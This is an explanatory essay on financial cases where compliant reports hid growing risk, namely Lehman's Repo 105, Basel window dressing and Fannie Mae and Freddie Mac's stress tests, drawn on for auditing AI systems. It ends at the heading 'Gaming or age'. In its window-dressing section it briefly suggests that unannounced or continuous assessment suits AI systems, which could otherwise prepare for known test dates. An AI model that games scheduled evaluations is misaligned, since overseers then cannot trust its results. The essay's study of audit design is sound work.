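# When compliance reports satisfy auditors while risk grows: cases from finance and their lessons for auditing AI systems

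## What financial reports, audits and bank supervision each promise

Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank for technology start-ups and their investors, failed on March 10, 2023, 14 days after its auditor, KPMG, had issued a clean opinion on its accounts. Companies publicly traded in the United States publish accounts every year, and an outside accounting firm, the external auditor, checks those accounts and signs an opinion on them. A bank also answers to a supervisor, the public authority that oversees its safety and sends staff, called examiners, to inspect it. *This Industry Is a Joke* (2025), a report by the minority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, takes no position on whether KPMG broke any auditing standard. The opinion may have met those standards and still given depositors almost no information about whether the bank would be open two weeks later.

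### A small bank

A balance sheet lists what a firm owns (its assets) on one day and where the money for them came from. Here is one for an invented bank, in millions of dollars.

| Assets | | Funding | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 10 | Deposits | 80 |
| Loans | 50 | Short-term borrowing | 12 |
| Government bonds | 40 | Equity | 8 |
| Total | 100 | Total | 100 |

Deposits and borrowing are debts. Equity is what the shareholders would have left if the bank sold every asset at its stated value and paid every debt, so shareholders bear losses before depositors and lenders do. Leverage is assets divided by equity, here 100/8, or 12.5. If borrowers default on loans worth 4 and the bank recovers nothing, assets fall to 96, equity falls to 4 and leverage rises to 24. A loss of 4% of the assets has halved the shareholders' stake, and a loss of more than 8 would leave the bank unable to repay all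 its debts.

The capital ratio is the inverse of leverage. It is the bank's own funds divided by its assets, in this case 8%. Rule-makers usually weight the assets for risk first. Suppose loans have a risk weight of 100%, while cash and government bonds have a weight of 0%. The weighted assets then come to 50, and the same 8 of equity produces a ratio of 16%. Both percentages are correct, but both depend on the value at which each asset enters the balance sheet, and the higher one also depends on the weights. Rule-makers set the valuation rules and the weights long before an auditor or examiner starts work.

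### What the auditor undertakes

A company's managers write its accounts, following accounting principles set by the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private non-profit. The auditor follows standards from another non-profit, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after a run of corporate scandals. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, oversees both boards. *Financial Assurance* (2024), from the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, describes audits as reviews of claims that management has certified. The auditor therefore starts from management's figures and checks whether they are right, and considers threats to the bank's survival mainly where they affect a figure or a disclosure.

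Under the PCAOB's *AS 3101*, an unqualified, or clean, opinion means that the auditor followed the board's standards and concluded that the accounts, taken as a whole, present the company's position fairly, in all material respects, under the applicable accounting rules. A qualified opinion, under the PCAOB's *AS 3105*, makes the same statement "except for" the effects of a named matter. An adverse opinion means that the accounts do not present the position fairly, and a disclaimer means that the auditor could not do enough work to form an opinion. A clean report usually also describes one or more "critical audit matters", where a material item called for especially difficult judgement, but these do not change the opinion. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations notes that some critics dismiss them as "pseudo-transparency".

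The PCAOB's *AS 2105* uses the Supreme Court's definition of "material", under which a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have viewed it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information. To plan the audit, the auditor has to convert that test into a specific amount of money, then look for errors that exceed it, singly or together. For the small bank, the amount might be 0.3. The auditor sets lower amounts for accounts where a smaller error would influence an investor, such as dealings with insiders. These amounts apply only to errors in the accounts. A bond holding that could wipe out the bank's equity is not an error if the bank values it by the rules and makes the required disclosures.

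Auditors promise "reasonable assurance", which the PCAOB's *AS 1000* defines as a high level of assurance, but not an absolute one. They examine only a sample of the evidence and do not promise to find every material error. *AS 1000* applies only to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2024, so KPMG worked under earlier standards, but the phrase "reasonable assurance" is much older.

Most large public companies must also hire an auditor to give an opinion on their internal control over financial reporting, the procedures that keep the accounts reliable. Federal law has required such controls since 1977. The Center for Audit Quality, a body of the audit profession, traces the auditor's opinion on them to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 in its *Guide to Internal Control over Financial Reporting* (2019). Readers can easily mistake control over reporting for internal control in the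 broad sense, which at a bank also covers operations and compliance with the law. The guide treats control over reporting as only one element of internal control.

For this opinion, the PCAOB's *AS 2201* requires the auditor to look for a "material weakness", a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will not be prevented or caught. A single material weakness makes the controls ineffective. But the auditor does not have to test a control whose failure could not plausibly cause a material misstatement, so a bank can manage its exposure to interest rates badly and still pass if it records the results correctly. In practice, the boundary between financial reporting and risk management is less clear, because the auditor must also evaluate the general control environment and may need to test the company's own process for assessing risk.

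The going-concern judgement comes closest to the question a depositor would ask. Companies ordinarily prepare their accounts on the assumption that they will carry on and pay their debts. The PCAOB's *AS 2415* requires the auditor to evaluate whether there is "substantial doubt" that the company can do so, for a period ending no later than one year after the date of the accounts. If an auditor signs December 31 accounts in late February, the judgement covers at most the next ten months.

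The auditor starts with what the ordinary audit work has found, such as repeated losses, a default or the loss of a main customer, and does not have to design procedures solely to assess whether the company can stay in business. If the facts together raise substantial doubt about that, the auditor examines management's plans to sell assets, borrow or raise equity, and considers whether those plans are likely to work. If the doubt remains, the auditor adds an explanatory paragraph to the report, though the opinion itself can still be clean.

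The PCAOB states that the auditor "is not responsible for predicting future conditions or events", and that readers should not take the absence of a warning as assurance that the company will survive. It sets no numerical threshold for doubt about a company's survival. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, many auditors wait to express doubt until it is probable that the company cannot meet its debts as they fall due. The procedure probably suits a slow decline better than a bank run, because a manufacturer that loses money for three years leaves evidence for the auditor to find, whereas depositors can decide to withdraw their money in an afternoon. By April 2025 the PCAOB was considering how to revise the standard.

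### What the supervisor asks

A bank supervisor assesses whether a bank is safe and sound. This includes how well the bank is managed, how quickly it can raise cash and how it handles risk, whether or not its accounts contain errors. In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and state agencies share this work. Supervisors can tell a bank to change what it does, but SEC rules forbid auditors to make operating decisions for their clients.

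Auditors and bank examiners also report to different people. The auditor publishes a standardized opinion once a year. Examiners put their criticisms in letters to the bank, which the auditor is allowed to read but depositors are not. Depositors, the outsiders with the most to lose, can therefore read a clean audit opinion without learning about the examiners' concerns.

Auditors and supervisors also work from different documents. Published accounts are written for investors and follow accounting principles. Banks file regulatory returns with their supervisor, using the supervisor's form and definitions. US banks file one every quarter, known as the Call Report, and the public can read most of it. The capital in a return can differ from the equity in the accounts because supervisors add some items and exclude others. The audit opinion covers the accounts but not the return. Still, both documents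 draw on the same ledgers. If the small bank carries its bonds at cost in its accounts, it will normally do the same in its return, and a supervisor who relies on the capital ratio is then relying on that valuation. Examiners have the power to look beyond it, but the form doesn't require them to.

### The expectation gap

The expectation gap is the difference between what the public thinks an audit assures and what the auditor agrees to check. The term goes back to a 1974 paper by Carl Liggio, then general counsel of an accounting firm, and later writers have broadened it. *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019), published by the global accountancy body ACCA, uses it to cover public misunderstanding of what auditors do, auditors' failures to do what the standards require, and the public's wish for auditors to do more. The definition above is narrower and is closest to the first of these.

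ACCA surveyed 11,000 people in 11 countries, not including the United States. Only 34% picked the right description of an auditor's role, though the wrong answers were close to the right one. One described the auditor as "verifying" the accuracy of accounts, when the auditor gives an opinion on them. The more telling result is that 55% believed existing standards would prevent companies from failing if auditors followed them, which none of the standards described above aims to do.

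Accountants have an interest in blaming the expectation gap on public ignorance, and ACCA concedes that some in the profession may have done so to resist change. *Audit expectation gap* (Deepal and Jayamaha, 2022) reviewed 57 articles and found that most scholars blame unrealistic expectations, and that the gap will never close entirely. It also describes a finer division, proposed by Porter in 1993, between expectations that no auditor could reasonably meet, standards that require too little, and auditors who do less than the standards require. A regulator can discipline an auditor who broke a standard, but that won't help if the standard itself requires too little.

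### Which failures count as cases

A company that fails soon after a clean opinion is therefore weak evidence that anything went wrong with the reporting. The cases from finance that bear on the problem meet four conditions:

- a standard report existed, in a form that rules or settled practice laid down;
- those who checked the report accepted it or let it stand;
- the report's purpose was to show a certain risk;
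- that risk grew while the report remained acceptable.

The condition about purpose excludes the most cases. Audit opinions are not designed to judge a bank's strategy, so an opinion that doesn't mention a reckless strategy has not failed. A capital ratio is meant to show how much loss a bank can absorb, so a ratio that overstates this has failed. Supervisors rarely sign anything like an audit opinion, so a supervisor who reads a return and does nothing counts as having accepted it. The growth of the risk needs separate evidence, from internal documents, later losses or some other measure, because it is easy to pick out the relevant warning after a collapse.

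### Fraud, rule-fitting and omission

A report can meet those conditions in three ways. One is fraud, where the report contains a statement that somebody knows is false. For example, if 5 of the small bank's 50 in loans went to borrowers who do not exist, its true equity is 3.

A firm can also engage in rule-fitting, arranging its affairs so that its report looks good under the rules. For example, the small bank could sell bonds worth 12 outright on the last day of the quarter and use the cash to repay short-term borrowing, then borrow again the next morning and buy back similar bonds. It accurately reports assets of 88 and leverage of 11 for that day, but its leverage is 12.5 for the rest of the quarter. Accountants call this window dressing.

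The third is omission, where the measure leaves out the risk even though the bank and its auditor are honest. Suppose interest rates rise and the market value of the small bank's bonds drops from 40 to 34. The accounting rules let the bank carry the bonds at cost if it intends to hold them to maturity and is able to. Its reported equity then stays at 8 and its weighted capital ratio at 16%. At market prices, its equity would be 2.

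These categories overlap. Rule-fitting becomes fraud when the presentation misleads in a way the law forbids, and people argue for years about where that point lies. An innocent omission can become rule-fitting once managers notice which risks the ratio does not count and take more of them. This shift fits Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to fail once people use it for control.

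Fraud is the least instructive of the three, because auditors already have a duty to look for it. The SEC's *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* restates that duty, which is to obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of material misstatement, whether from fraud or error. When auditors miss a fraud, the remedy is broadly more and better checking. More checking of the same kind does not fix rule-fitting or omission, which require a change in what the report measures or when it measures it. A second, more suspicious auditor with a larger sample would still confirm the leverage of 11 and the ratio of 16%, because both figures follow the rules.

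Policymakers have begun to borrow from finance in their approach to artificial intelligence. The NTIA calls financial assurance "an obvious referent" for AI assurance, and passes on proposals for an oversight board modeled on the PCAOB and for yearly audits of AI companies' risk controls. It judges the financial system "relatively effective in providing assurance about audited financials". That is a fair claim about whether accounts follow the rules, but whether the rules capture the risk is a separate question. The rules for measuring what an AI model might do are also far newer than the rules for valuing a bond.

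## Lehman Brothers: assets moved off the balance sheet at quarter end

Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, shrank its balance sheet for the reporting date and let it grow back a few days later. The small bank had done the same on a far smaller scale when it sold its bonds for one night, but it sold them outright. Lehman agreed in advance to buy its securities back, so in substance it had borrowed against them, but it booked the deals, which it called Repo 105, as sales. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008, and the court later appointed the lawyer Anton Valukas as examiner. In *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, Valukas (2010) reconstructed the practice from e-mails, accounting records and interviews.

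### One transaction

In an ordinary repo, a bank hands over securities for cash and agrees to buy them back, often within days. To protect the lender in case the securities lose value, the bank hands over securities worth slightly more than the cash it borrows. The difference is called the haircut, and on government bonds it was usually about 2% at the time. Like other investment banks, Lehman raised tens of billions of dollars this way every day.

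A Repo 105 transaction had four steps:

1. Lehman handed over bonds worth at least $105 for every $100 of cash. (A variant for shares, Repo 108, required $108. The totals below include both.)
2. It recorded a sale. The bonds left the balance sheet, and $100 of cash came on, together with a $5 asset for the right to buy back $105 of bonds for $100. Lehman recorded no debt.
3. It used the cash to repay other short-term borrowing.
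4. Usually seven to ten days after the first step, it borrowed elsewhere, repaid the $100 with interest and took the bonds back.

Lehman received the interest on the bonds throughout. It used the same contracts and largely the same lenders as for ordinary repos. It could have raised the money more cheaply with an ordinary repo.

The third step lowers leverage. Valukas illustrates this with a simplified balance sheet for Lehman, shown here in billions of dollars and without the small $5 asset.

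| | Start | Ordinary repo of 50 | Ordinary repo, then repay debt | Repo 105 of 50 | Repo 105, then repay debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 7.5 | 57.5 | 7.5 | 57.5 | 7.5 |
| Securities | 350 | 350 | 350 | 300 | 300 |
| Other assets | 442.5 | 442.5 | 442.5 | 442.5 | 442.5 |
| Total assets | 800 | 850 | 800 | 800 | 750 |
| Recorded debts | 773 | 823 | 773 | 773 | 723 |
| Equity | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
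| Leverage | 29.6 | 31.5 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 27.8 |

If Lehman borrows 50 through an ordinary repo and uses the cash to repay 50 of other debt, its total assets and debts stay the same. If it borrows through Repo 105 instead, its reported assets and debts both fall by 50. Lehman still owes the money to the lender that holds its bonds, but its balance sheet doesn't show that debt.

### How a loan became a sale

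Lehman designed the program in 2001, soon after the American accounting rule SFAS 140 took effect. Under that rule, a firm has sold an asset only if it has given up control of it. A firm that must buy its bonds back normally hasn't given up control, so an ordinary repo stays on the balance sheet as a loan. But control also depended on whether the cash from the deal would cover substantially all the cost of buying identical bonds if the other side failed to return the originals. The rule gave 98% as a typical level at which the firm still had control.

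Lehman had $100 of cash against $105 of bonds, or about 95% of their value. It concluded that this was too little to replace the bonds and that it had therefore given up control of them. Lehman offered the larger haircut to get this accounting result, and lenders did not usually ask for it. The reasoning is backwards in economic terms, because a borrower who has handed over more collateral has a stronger reason to want it back.

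SFAS 140 also required that the securities be out of reach of Lehman's creditors even if Lehman went bankrupt. Whether they were is a legal question, so an auditor will usually want a lawyer's letter, known as a true sale opinion. Lehman could not get one from any American law firm, but Linklaters, a London firm, provided one under English law, addressed to Lehman's London subsidiary. Lehman's American companies therefore passed their bonds to the London subsidiary through an internal repo, and the subsidiary made the deal with the outside lender. The only version of the letter that Valukas could find does not mention SFAS 140 or American accounting principles.

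The device would probably have failed under the international accounting standards used outside the United States. Philippe Danjou, a member of the board that writes those standards, suspected that most such transactions "would have stayed on the balance sheet", according to a Reuters interview relayed in Going Concern's *Accounting News Roundup* (2010).

### The quarter ends of 2007 and 2008

From the middle of 2007, investors and rating agencies pressed investment banks to reduce leverage. A downgrade would have cost Lehman cash almost at once, because it would have had to post more collateral. One internal estimate put the amount at $1.7 billion for a one-notch downgrade. In January 2008 its chief executive, Richard Fuld, ordered the firm to halve its positions in property and in loans to heavily indebted companies. These were hard to sell without large losses, and low sale prices would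 have cast doubt on Lehman's valuations of the assets it kept. An internal paper from February 2007 had already proposed using more Repo 105 to avoid such sales before quarter end.

Lehman reported a ratio it called net leverage, which it told investors was "more meaningful" than the simple ratio. To calculate it, Lehman subtracted items such as collateral held against loans to others from its total assets, then divided the result by tangible equity, which excludes goodwill. Valukas gives the net leverage ratio as Lehman published it and as it would have been if Lehman had not moved assets off the balance sheet at quarter end.

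| Quarter end | Repo 105 ($ billion) | Reported net leverage | Without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 30, 2007 | 38.6 | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 29, 2008 | 49.1 | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 31, 2008 | 50.38 | 12.1 | 13.9 |

In the May figures, $50.38 billion of extra assets raises the ratio by 1.8, which implies tangible equity of about $28 billion. At the reported ratio of 12.1, net assets were about $340 billion. Adding the missing securities back brings net assets to about $390 billion, or 13.9 times equity. The equity and net asset figures are approximate because they come from ratios with one decimal place.

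The bonds soon came back. On April 7, 2008, Lehman's daily reports showed about $23 billion of Repo 105, less than half the amount at the end of February. At both quarter ends in 2008, Lehman used about twice its internal limit of $25 billion. It also had rules to keep usage fairly steady between reporting dates, which a former financial controller said ensured "a legitimate business purpose". Valukas found that Lehman did not follow these rules, and could see no reason for them except to keep the transactions inconspicuous.

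Investors could not have worked this out. Lehman stated in the notes to its accounts that it treated repurchase agreements as financings, and it never mentioned Repo 105 in its reports. On calls about the 2008 results, analysts repeatedly asked how Lehman was reducing leverage. Erin Callan, then chief financial officer, talked about transparency and sales of less liquid assets but did not mention Repo 105.

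### Whether 1.8 was enough to matter

That table gives Lehman's defenders some support. Reported net leverage fell by 4.0 between November and May, and it would have fallen by 3.9 without Repo 105. An investor who cared about the direction of leverage would have seen almost the same improvement either way.

Starting the comparison earlier makes little difference. Lehman had $24.5 billion in these transactions in November 2006, which would have lowered its leverage ratio by about 1.4, based on its tangible equity of $17.4 billion in the middle of that year. The transactions were therefore making Lehman's leverage look lower well before the crisis, and the effect was only somewhat larger by 2008, so the objection is mostly right about the trend.

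It is weaker on the level of net leverage. Without Repo 105, the ratio would have been 13.9 instead of 12.1, or 15% higher. Ernst & Young, Lehman's auditor, recorded in its working papers that a change of 0.1 usually counted as material, and Repo 105 changed the ratio by 18 times that. But as the auditor pointed out, Lehman used that threshold to decide whether to reopen closed books, so it does not settle what would have mattered to an investor.

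Rating agencies, regulators and several directors told Valukas that they would have wanted to know about the transactions. One director, Henry Kaufman, disagreed. He did not think $50 billion was significant even if it moved the ratio by about two points, though he thought four or five points would be. People who have just watched a firm collapse tend to wish they had known more about it, so these interviews are weaker evidence than what Lehman's managers did beforehand. The managers paid extra for the transactions and pushed hard to complete them in the last days of each quarter. "Cost is irrelevant, we need to do it", one wrote on February 28, 2008. They evidently believed that people outside the firm would react differently to the lower ratio.

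Repo 105 worked only with securities that lenders were happy to hold, mostly government bonds. Lehman tried to use less liquid assets, but no lender would take them. So at each quarter end the safest assets left the balance sheet while the property and loans stayed, yet both versions of the ratio improved.

Even an accurate leverage figure would not have shown how little cash Lehman could raise. In his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *The Role of the Accounting Profession in Preventing Another Financial Crisis*, Valukas (2011) described a second reported number, the "liquidity pool" of assets that Lehman could supposedly turn into cash at short notice. Lehman announced a pool of about $41 billion on September 10, 2008. Two days later it could readily convert less than $2 billion, because it had been counting assets already deposited with or pledged to its clearing banks. The SEC and the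 Federal Reserve knew Lehman counted these assets and disagreed internally with the practice, but did not make it change its public figure. Ernst & Young told the examiner that the make-up of the pool was a matter for the regulators.

Valukas thought that an earlier, fair picture of Lehman's finances might have allowed the board and regulators to arrange a "smoother landing", but he did not find that auditors or regulators could have prevented the collapse. The evidence probably does not support a stronger conclusion than his.

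### What Ernst & Young knew

Ernst & Young had known about the Repo 105 policy for years. William Schlich, its lead partner on the audit, told Valukas that the firm never approved the policy but "bec[a]me comfortable" with it for the purpose of auditing the accounts. He described the review as theoretical. The auditors checked whether Lehman had read SFAS 140 correctly, but not whether actual transactions complied with it. Schlich did not know whether anyone in the American firm had read the Linklaters letter. Ernst & Young's British firm audited the London subsidiary.

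In August and November 2007, Lehman gave its auditors, Ernst & Young, a document that listed Repo 105 among the ways it reduced its balance sheet, with totals of $24.5 billion for November 2006 and $29.3 billion for February 2007. Those figures were already old, and the auditors did not ask whether usage was rising. In April 2008, Ernst & Young staff were also trying to confirm a balance of $4.818 billion for the buy-back contracts that the transactions created. Each contract was worth $5 for every $100 borrowed, or somewhat more where the haircut was larger, so the balance indicates borrowing in the tens of billions of dollars, but there is no evidence that anyone calculated this.

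On May 16, 2008, Matthew Lee, a senior vice president responsible for Lehman's global balance sheet, sent senior managers a letter alleging possible breaches of the firm's ethics code. He made six allegations, including that Lehman had tens of billions of dollars in balances it could not substantiate and that it did not value illiquid assets realistically. He did not mention Repo 105 in the letter, but he raised it on June 12, when Schlich and a colleague, Hillary Hansen, interviewed him. Hansen's notes record that Lehman had used Repo 105 to move $50 billion in assets off its balance sheet and had taken them back days later.

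The next day Ernst & Young met the audit committee, the directors who oversee the auditor, and did not tell them this. The committee's chairman had asked for an investigation of every allegation Lee made, in the letter or afterwards. The auditors attended two more committee meetings in July without raising it. Hansen did ask a Lehman executive, Gerard Reilly, about the figure. According to Schlich, Reilly said he knew nothing of a $50 billion total. But a document that Reilly sent to the incoming chief financial officer on June 17 gave the total as $50.3 billion. Reilly died before the examiner reported, and there are no notes of the conversation.

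Ernst & Young signed its review of the second-quarter accounts on July 10. Schlich told the examiner that he did not remember Lee mentioning Repo 105, though he did not dispute Hansen's notes. In later testimony quoted by Going Concern, Lee said the auditors knew about Repo 105 but "did not appear to know that the number was so large".

### The auditor's defence

According to Valukas, Ernst & Young argued that investment banks routinely adjust their balance sheets at quarter end, and that Lehman's other off-balance-sheet deals were far larger than Repo 105. The firm saw its job as checking that the accounting was correct. If it was, the firm held, the motive, volume and timing of the transactions did not matter. It also argued that accounting principles did not require the net leverage measure, and that management and its lawyers were mainly responsible for management's commentary on the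 results. The firm had planned further tests of Lee's allegations for the annual audit, and said that a quarterly review did not require them.

Much of this defence fits the limits on auditing described earlier, and a quarterly review is less thorough than an audit. But it does not cover Lehman's statement that it treated its repurchase agreements as financings, which was wrong for some $50 billion of repos. That statement was in the notes to the accounts, which auditors report on, not in management's commentary.

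Valukas also cites federal court decisions holding that accounts can mislead as a whole even if they comply with each rule. The case against Lehman's disclosure therefore would not depend on whether Repo 105 complied with SFAS 140, so he did not decide that question. In the terms used earlier, Repo 105 was rule-fitting at the disputed boundary with fraud.

He found only "colorable" claims, meaning that there was enough credible evidence for a court to find wrongdoing if it accepted that evidence. The claims were for professional malpractice by Ernst & Young and breach of duty by Fuld and three successive chief financial officers, Chris O'Meara, Callan and Ian Lowitt. These findings were not verdicts, and litigation was still pending when he testified in April 2011.

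Most of the people he named said they had relied on someone else. Fuld said he relied on his chief legal officer and chief financial officers. Callan relied on an internal certification by O'Meara, and Lowitt relied on one by Callan. Lowitt also believed that Ernst & Young had approved the transactions years before. The auditors relied on the executives and the lawyers, and Lehman's outside disclosure lawyer said nobody had told him about Repo 105.

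The SEC did not find it either. PBS's *Regulators criticized at Lehman hearing* quotes the examiner as saying he saw nothing to suggest that the agency asked "even the most fundamental questions" that might have uncovered it. Bloomberg News' *SEC's Kroeker Says Lehman Report Prompted Closer Look at Audits* reports that the SEC's chief accountant told the same Senate hearing in 2011 that the examiner's report had led regulators to examine audit oversight more closely.

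### Window dressing since Lehman

Banks can still gain from looking smaller on a known date, which they can do without an accounting device. The Basel Committee, which drafts international rules for bank supervisors, scores the world's largest banks on how much damage their failure would do to the financial system. A higher score can mean a higher capital requirement. The committee has calculated the scores from each bank's financial year-end figures, so a bank that cuts its positions in late December and rebuilds them in January can lower its score.

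The committee found that banks were doing this, particularly with derivatives. FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank 'window dressing'* reports that the committee's research attributed about half of the year-end contractions it observed to window dressing. The other half had other explanations, so a dip at a reporting date is not necessarily manipulation. The trade article *Basel war on window-dressing may smooth liquidity, at a price* also connects the scoring rules with year-end swings in repo markets.

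In its consultation, the committee proposed that banks report values averaged over the year instead of the year-end figure, according to the trade publication Finadium. The committee asked whether to average month-end, quarter-end or daily values, and Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets* says that the committee preferred daily values. Month-end averaging gives a bank twelve dates to prepare for, which is harder than preparing for one but still possible. Daily averaging leaves no special date to prepare for, and unannounced or continuous assessment of AI systems is attractive for the same reason.

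A rough calculation from Lehman's figures suggests that averaging would have removed about half of the understatement in its reported leverage. Suppose Repo 105 stood at $50 billion for ten days of a 90-day quarter and at $23 billion for the other 80, for a daily average of $26 billion. With tangible equity of $28 billion, an averaged ratio would have understated leverage by about 0.9, compared with 1.8 for the quarter-end ratio. The rest would have remained because Lehman booked these loans as sales on ordinary days too. To remove it, someone would have had to change the accounting rule or make Lehman disclose the practice.

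A drawback of averaging is that if banks can no longer lower their scores by shrinking for a few days, some may stay smaller all year and have less capacity to lend and trade.

The change has been slow, and the Basel Committee's 2025 assessment still used data from the 2024 financial year-end. US regulators have proposed replacing the December 31 snapshot with daily or monthly averages in their own version of the capital charge, according to *Basel III Endgame*, a commentary by the consultancy Onepoint.

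## Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac: a published stress test passed until the rescue

Lehman's leverage ratio described the firm on a single day, whereas a stress test calculates whether a firm's capital would survive a specified bad scenario. From 2002 to 2008, the regulator of two American mortgage companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, ran a stress test every quarter, and in all 24 quarters both companies reported more capital than the test required. In September 2008 the government took control of both, and the Treasury eventually put $187.5 billion into them.

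### Two companies and a weak regulator

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from the lenders that made them. They keep some, bought with borrowed money, and bundle others into securities for investors. For a yearly fee, they guarantee the payments on those securities if borrowers default. In mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages. Investors assumed that the federal government stood behind both companies, so the companies could borrow at low interest rates no matter what risks they took.

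A 1992 law created their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and imposed two capital requirements. The simpler one was 2.5% of the assets on a company's balance sheet plus 0.45% of the mortgages it guaranteed off the balance sheet. The risk-based one, set by the stress test, was enough capital to keep the company's capital above zero through ten years of bad credit and interest-rate conditions, plus 30% for management and operations risk.

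The law also required the rule to be detailed enough for anyone with the data to run the test. Frame, Gerardi and Willen report in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* that OFHEO took almost a decade to finish the rule and printed every scenario, equation and parameter in the government's official journal. OFHEO's acting director, Mark Kinsey, told Congress in 1999 that the model "can't be a black box". In a 2002 paper published by Fannie Mae, Joseph Stiglitz and two other economists concluded that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

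### From house prices to required capital

The calculation began with house prices. The law required OFHEO to find the worst losses on loans made over at least two consecutive years in a group of adjoining states with at least 5% of the population. OFHEO chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. It then assumed that prices would follow the path they had taken in the West South Central census area from 1984 to 1993. Prices there rose by 2% over the first ten quarters before falling by 11% from peak to trough.

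The law itself set two paths for interest rates. In one, the yield on ten-year government bonds rose to 175% of its recent average, and in the other it fell to 50%. The law generally capped both moves at six percentage points. In both cases, the yield changed over twelve months and then stayed constant for nine years. For March 2008, OFHEO (2008) gave the stressed yields as 7.38% and 2.11%, which implies a recent average of about 4.2%.

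A statistical model then turned these paths into defaults. In each quarter a borrower could default, repay early or carry on, and the model gave the probability of default as

P(default) = e^D / (1 + e^D + e^R)

where D is a score for default and R a score for early repayment. Each score is a sum of published coefficients for features of the loan, such as its age and its original size relative to the price of the house. A loan for more than 90% of the price added 0.233 to D, and one for 60% or less added −1.150. The gap is 1.383, and e^1.383 is about 4, so the larger loan was about four times as likely to default, other things equal. House prices entered through the probability that the borrower owed more than the house was worth. Moving from the lowest band of that probability to the highest multiplied the odds of default by about 11.

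OFHEO next calculated the loss on each default. A foreclosed house sells at a discount, the sale costs money, and the company owes investors the interest that the borrower has stopped paying. Mortgage insurance covers part of this. OFHEO set the losses against income over the ten years and worked out how much capital each company would need at the start, under whichever interest-rate path was worse for it. It then multiplied that amount by 1.3. For Fannie Mae in June 2008, the falling-rate path produced a requirement of $36.3 billion, or about $27.9 billion before the multiplication. The rising-rate path produced only $6.2 billion, so it had no effect on the requirement.

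The test covered only mortgages that the companies already held or guaranteed. It assumed that they would do no new business for ten years.

### Surpluses in the last three quarters

OFHEO and its successor, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), published these results, in billions of dollars. The June figures come from FHFA (2008).

| Date | Company | Required by the test | Total capital | Surplus |
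|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2007 | Fannie Mae | 24.7 | 48.7 | 24.0 |
| | Freddie Mac | 14.1 | 40.9 | 26.8 |
| March 31, 2008 | Fannie Mae | 23.1 | 47.7 | 24.6 |
| | Freddie Mac | 26.1 | 42.2 | 16.1 |
| June 30, 2008 | Fannie Mae | 36.3 | 55.6 | 19.3 |
| | Freddie Mac | 20.1 | 42.9 | 22.8 |

Some of the changes are odd for a period of falling house prices. Fannie Mae's requirement fell in the first quarter of 2008 even though its credit costs rose. OFHEO attributed the drop mainly to lower administrative expenses and a dividend cut. Freddie Mac's requirement fell by $6 billion in the second quarter.

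On June 9, 2008, OFHEO classified both companies as "adequately capitalized". It had already lowered a surcharge on their simpler capital requirement, partly because they had promised to raise new capital. The next day OFHEO (2008) announced a correction to the stress test. Some of the test's equations had been recording profits on foreclosed mortgages, which significantly reduced the capital the test required. OFHEO had proposed the correction six months earlier, in December 2007, and then held a 90-day comment period while the housing market was crashing.

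Freddie Mac passed again in August. Dickerson (2008), writing to the company for FHFA, reported that its capital exceeded the risk-based requirement, based on figures that its own management had certified. In October, a month after taking control, FHFA reclassified both companies as undercapitalized as of June 30. It used a discretionary power and cited weakening credit, the companies' inability to raise money on normal terms, and the growing share of intangible assets in their capital. It did not claim that the calculations had been wrong. The director had that power throughout, so OFHEO never had to call either company sound just because it passed the test.

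### How far the model had drifted

Frame and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Boston, rebuilt the part of the test that dealt with 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had estimated the coefficients from loans made between 1979 and 1997. It never re-estimated them or added a variable, although lending practices changed a great deal in the following decade.

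They first gave the old model the true path of house prices and interest rates, so any error had to come from the model, not the scenario. The model still predicted that only about 0.5% of the loans would default over the two years from the end of 2007, when about 2% did. Over the whole crisis, defaults were four to five times the prediction.

Next they re-estimated the coefficients every quarter on the previous seven years of data, which cut the errors after 2006 by about half. The relationship between default and the size of the loan relative to the house price had changed. The original coefficients had implied that a loan for more than 90% of the house price was four times as likely to default as one for less than 60%. By the end of 2008, it was 16 times as likely.

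A third version added local unemployment, county house prices, credit scores and whether the borrower had documented their income. Unemployment and house prices accounted for most of the improvement in the forecasts. Credit scores and documentation, which people usually associate with reckless lending, added little.

They then ran all three versions through OFHEO's own house-price scenario and compared the estimated losses with the legal minimum of 0.45% for guarantees.

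| Default model | Estimated loss, third quarter of 2008 | First above 0.45% |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | 0.51% | Third quarter of 2008 |
| Re-estimated each quarter | 1.7% | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with added variables | 3.7% | Near the end of 2007 |

Updating the model would therefore have given about three more quarters of warning, and a harsher scenario would have added roughly another year. When the economists replaced OFHEO's price path with the actual fall of almost 18% after 2006, the best model estimated losses of 0.67% in the third quarter of 2006. But nobody at OFHEO could have known that path in advance. Frame and colleagues accept that a scenario milder than the eventual crash is not in itself a flaw, since a test severe enough to rule out any failure might cost more than it is worth. They criticize the ten quarters of rising prices at the start more strongly,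 because new mortgages are most likely to default in their first few years.

Even the improved versions imply, implausibly, that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital at all. This is because they assume the companies take on no new business. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not have included them. Congress's audit office had considered this issue in 2002 and advised against adding future loans, because any guess about them would be "inherently speculative". That objection was reasonable, but it meant the test could detect the risk of new loans only after the companies had bought them.

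### Gaming or age

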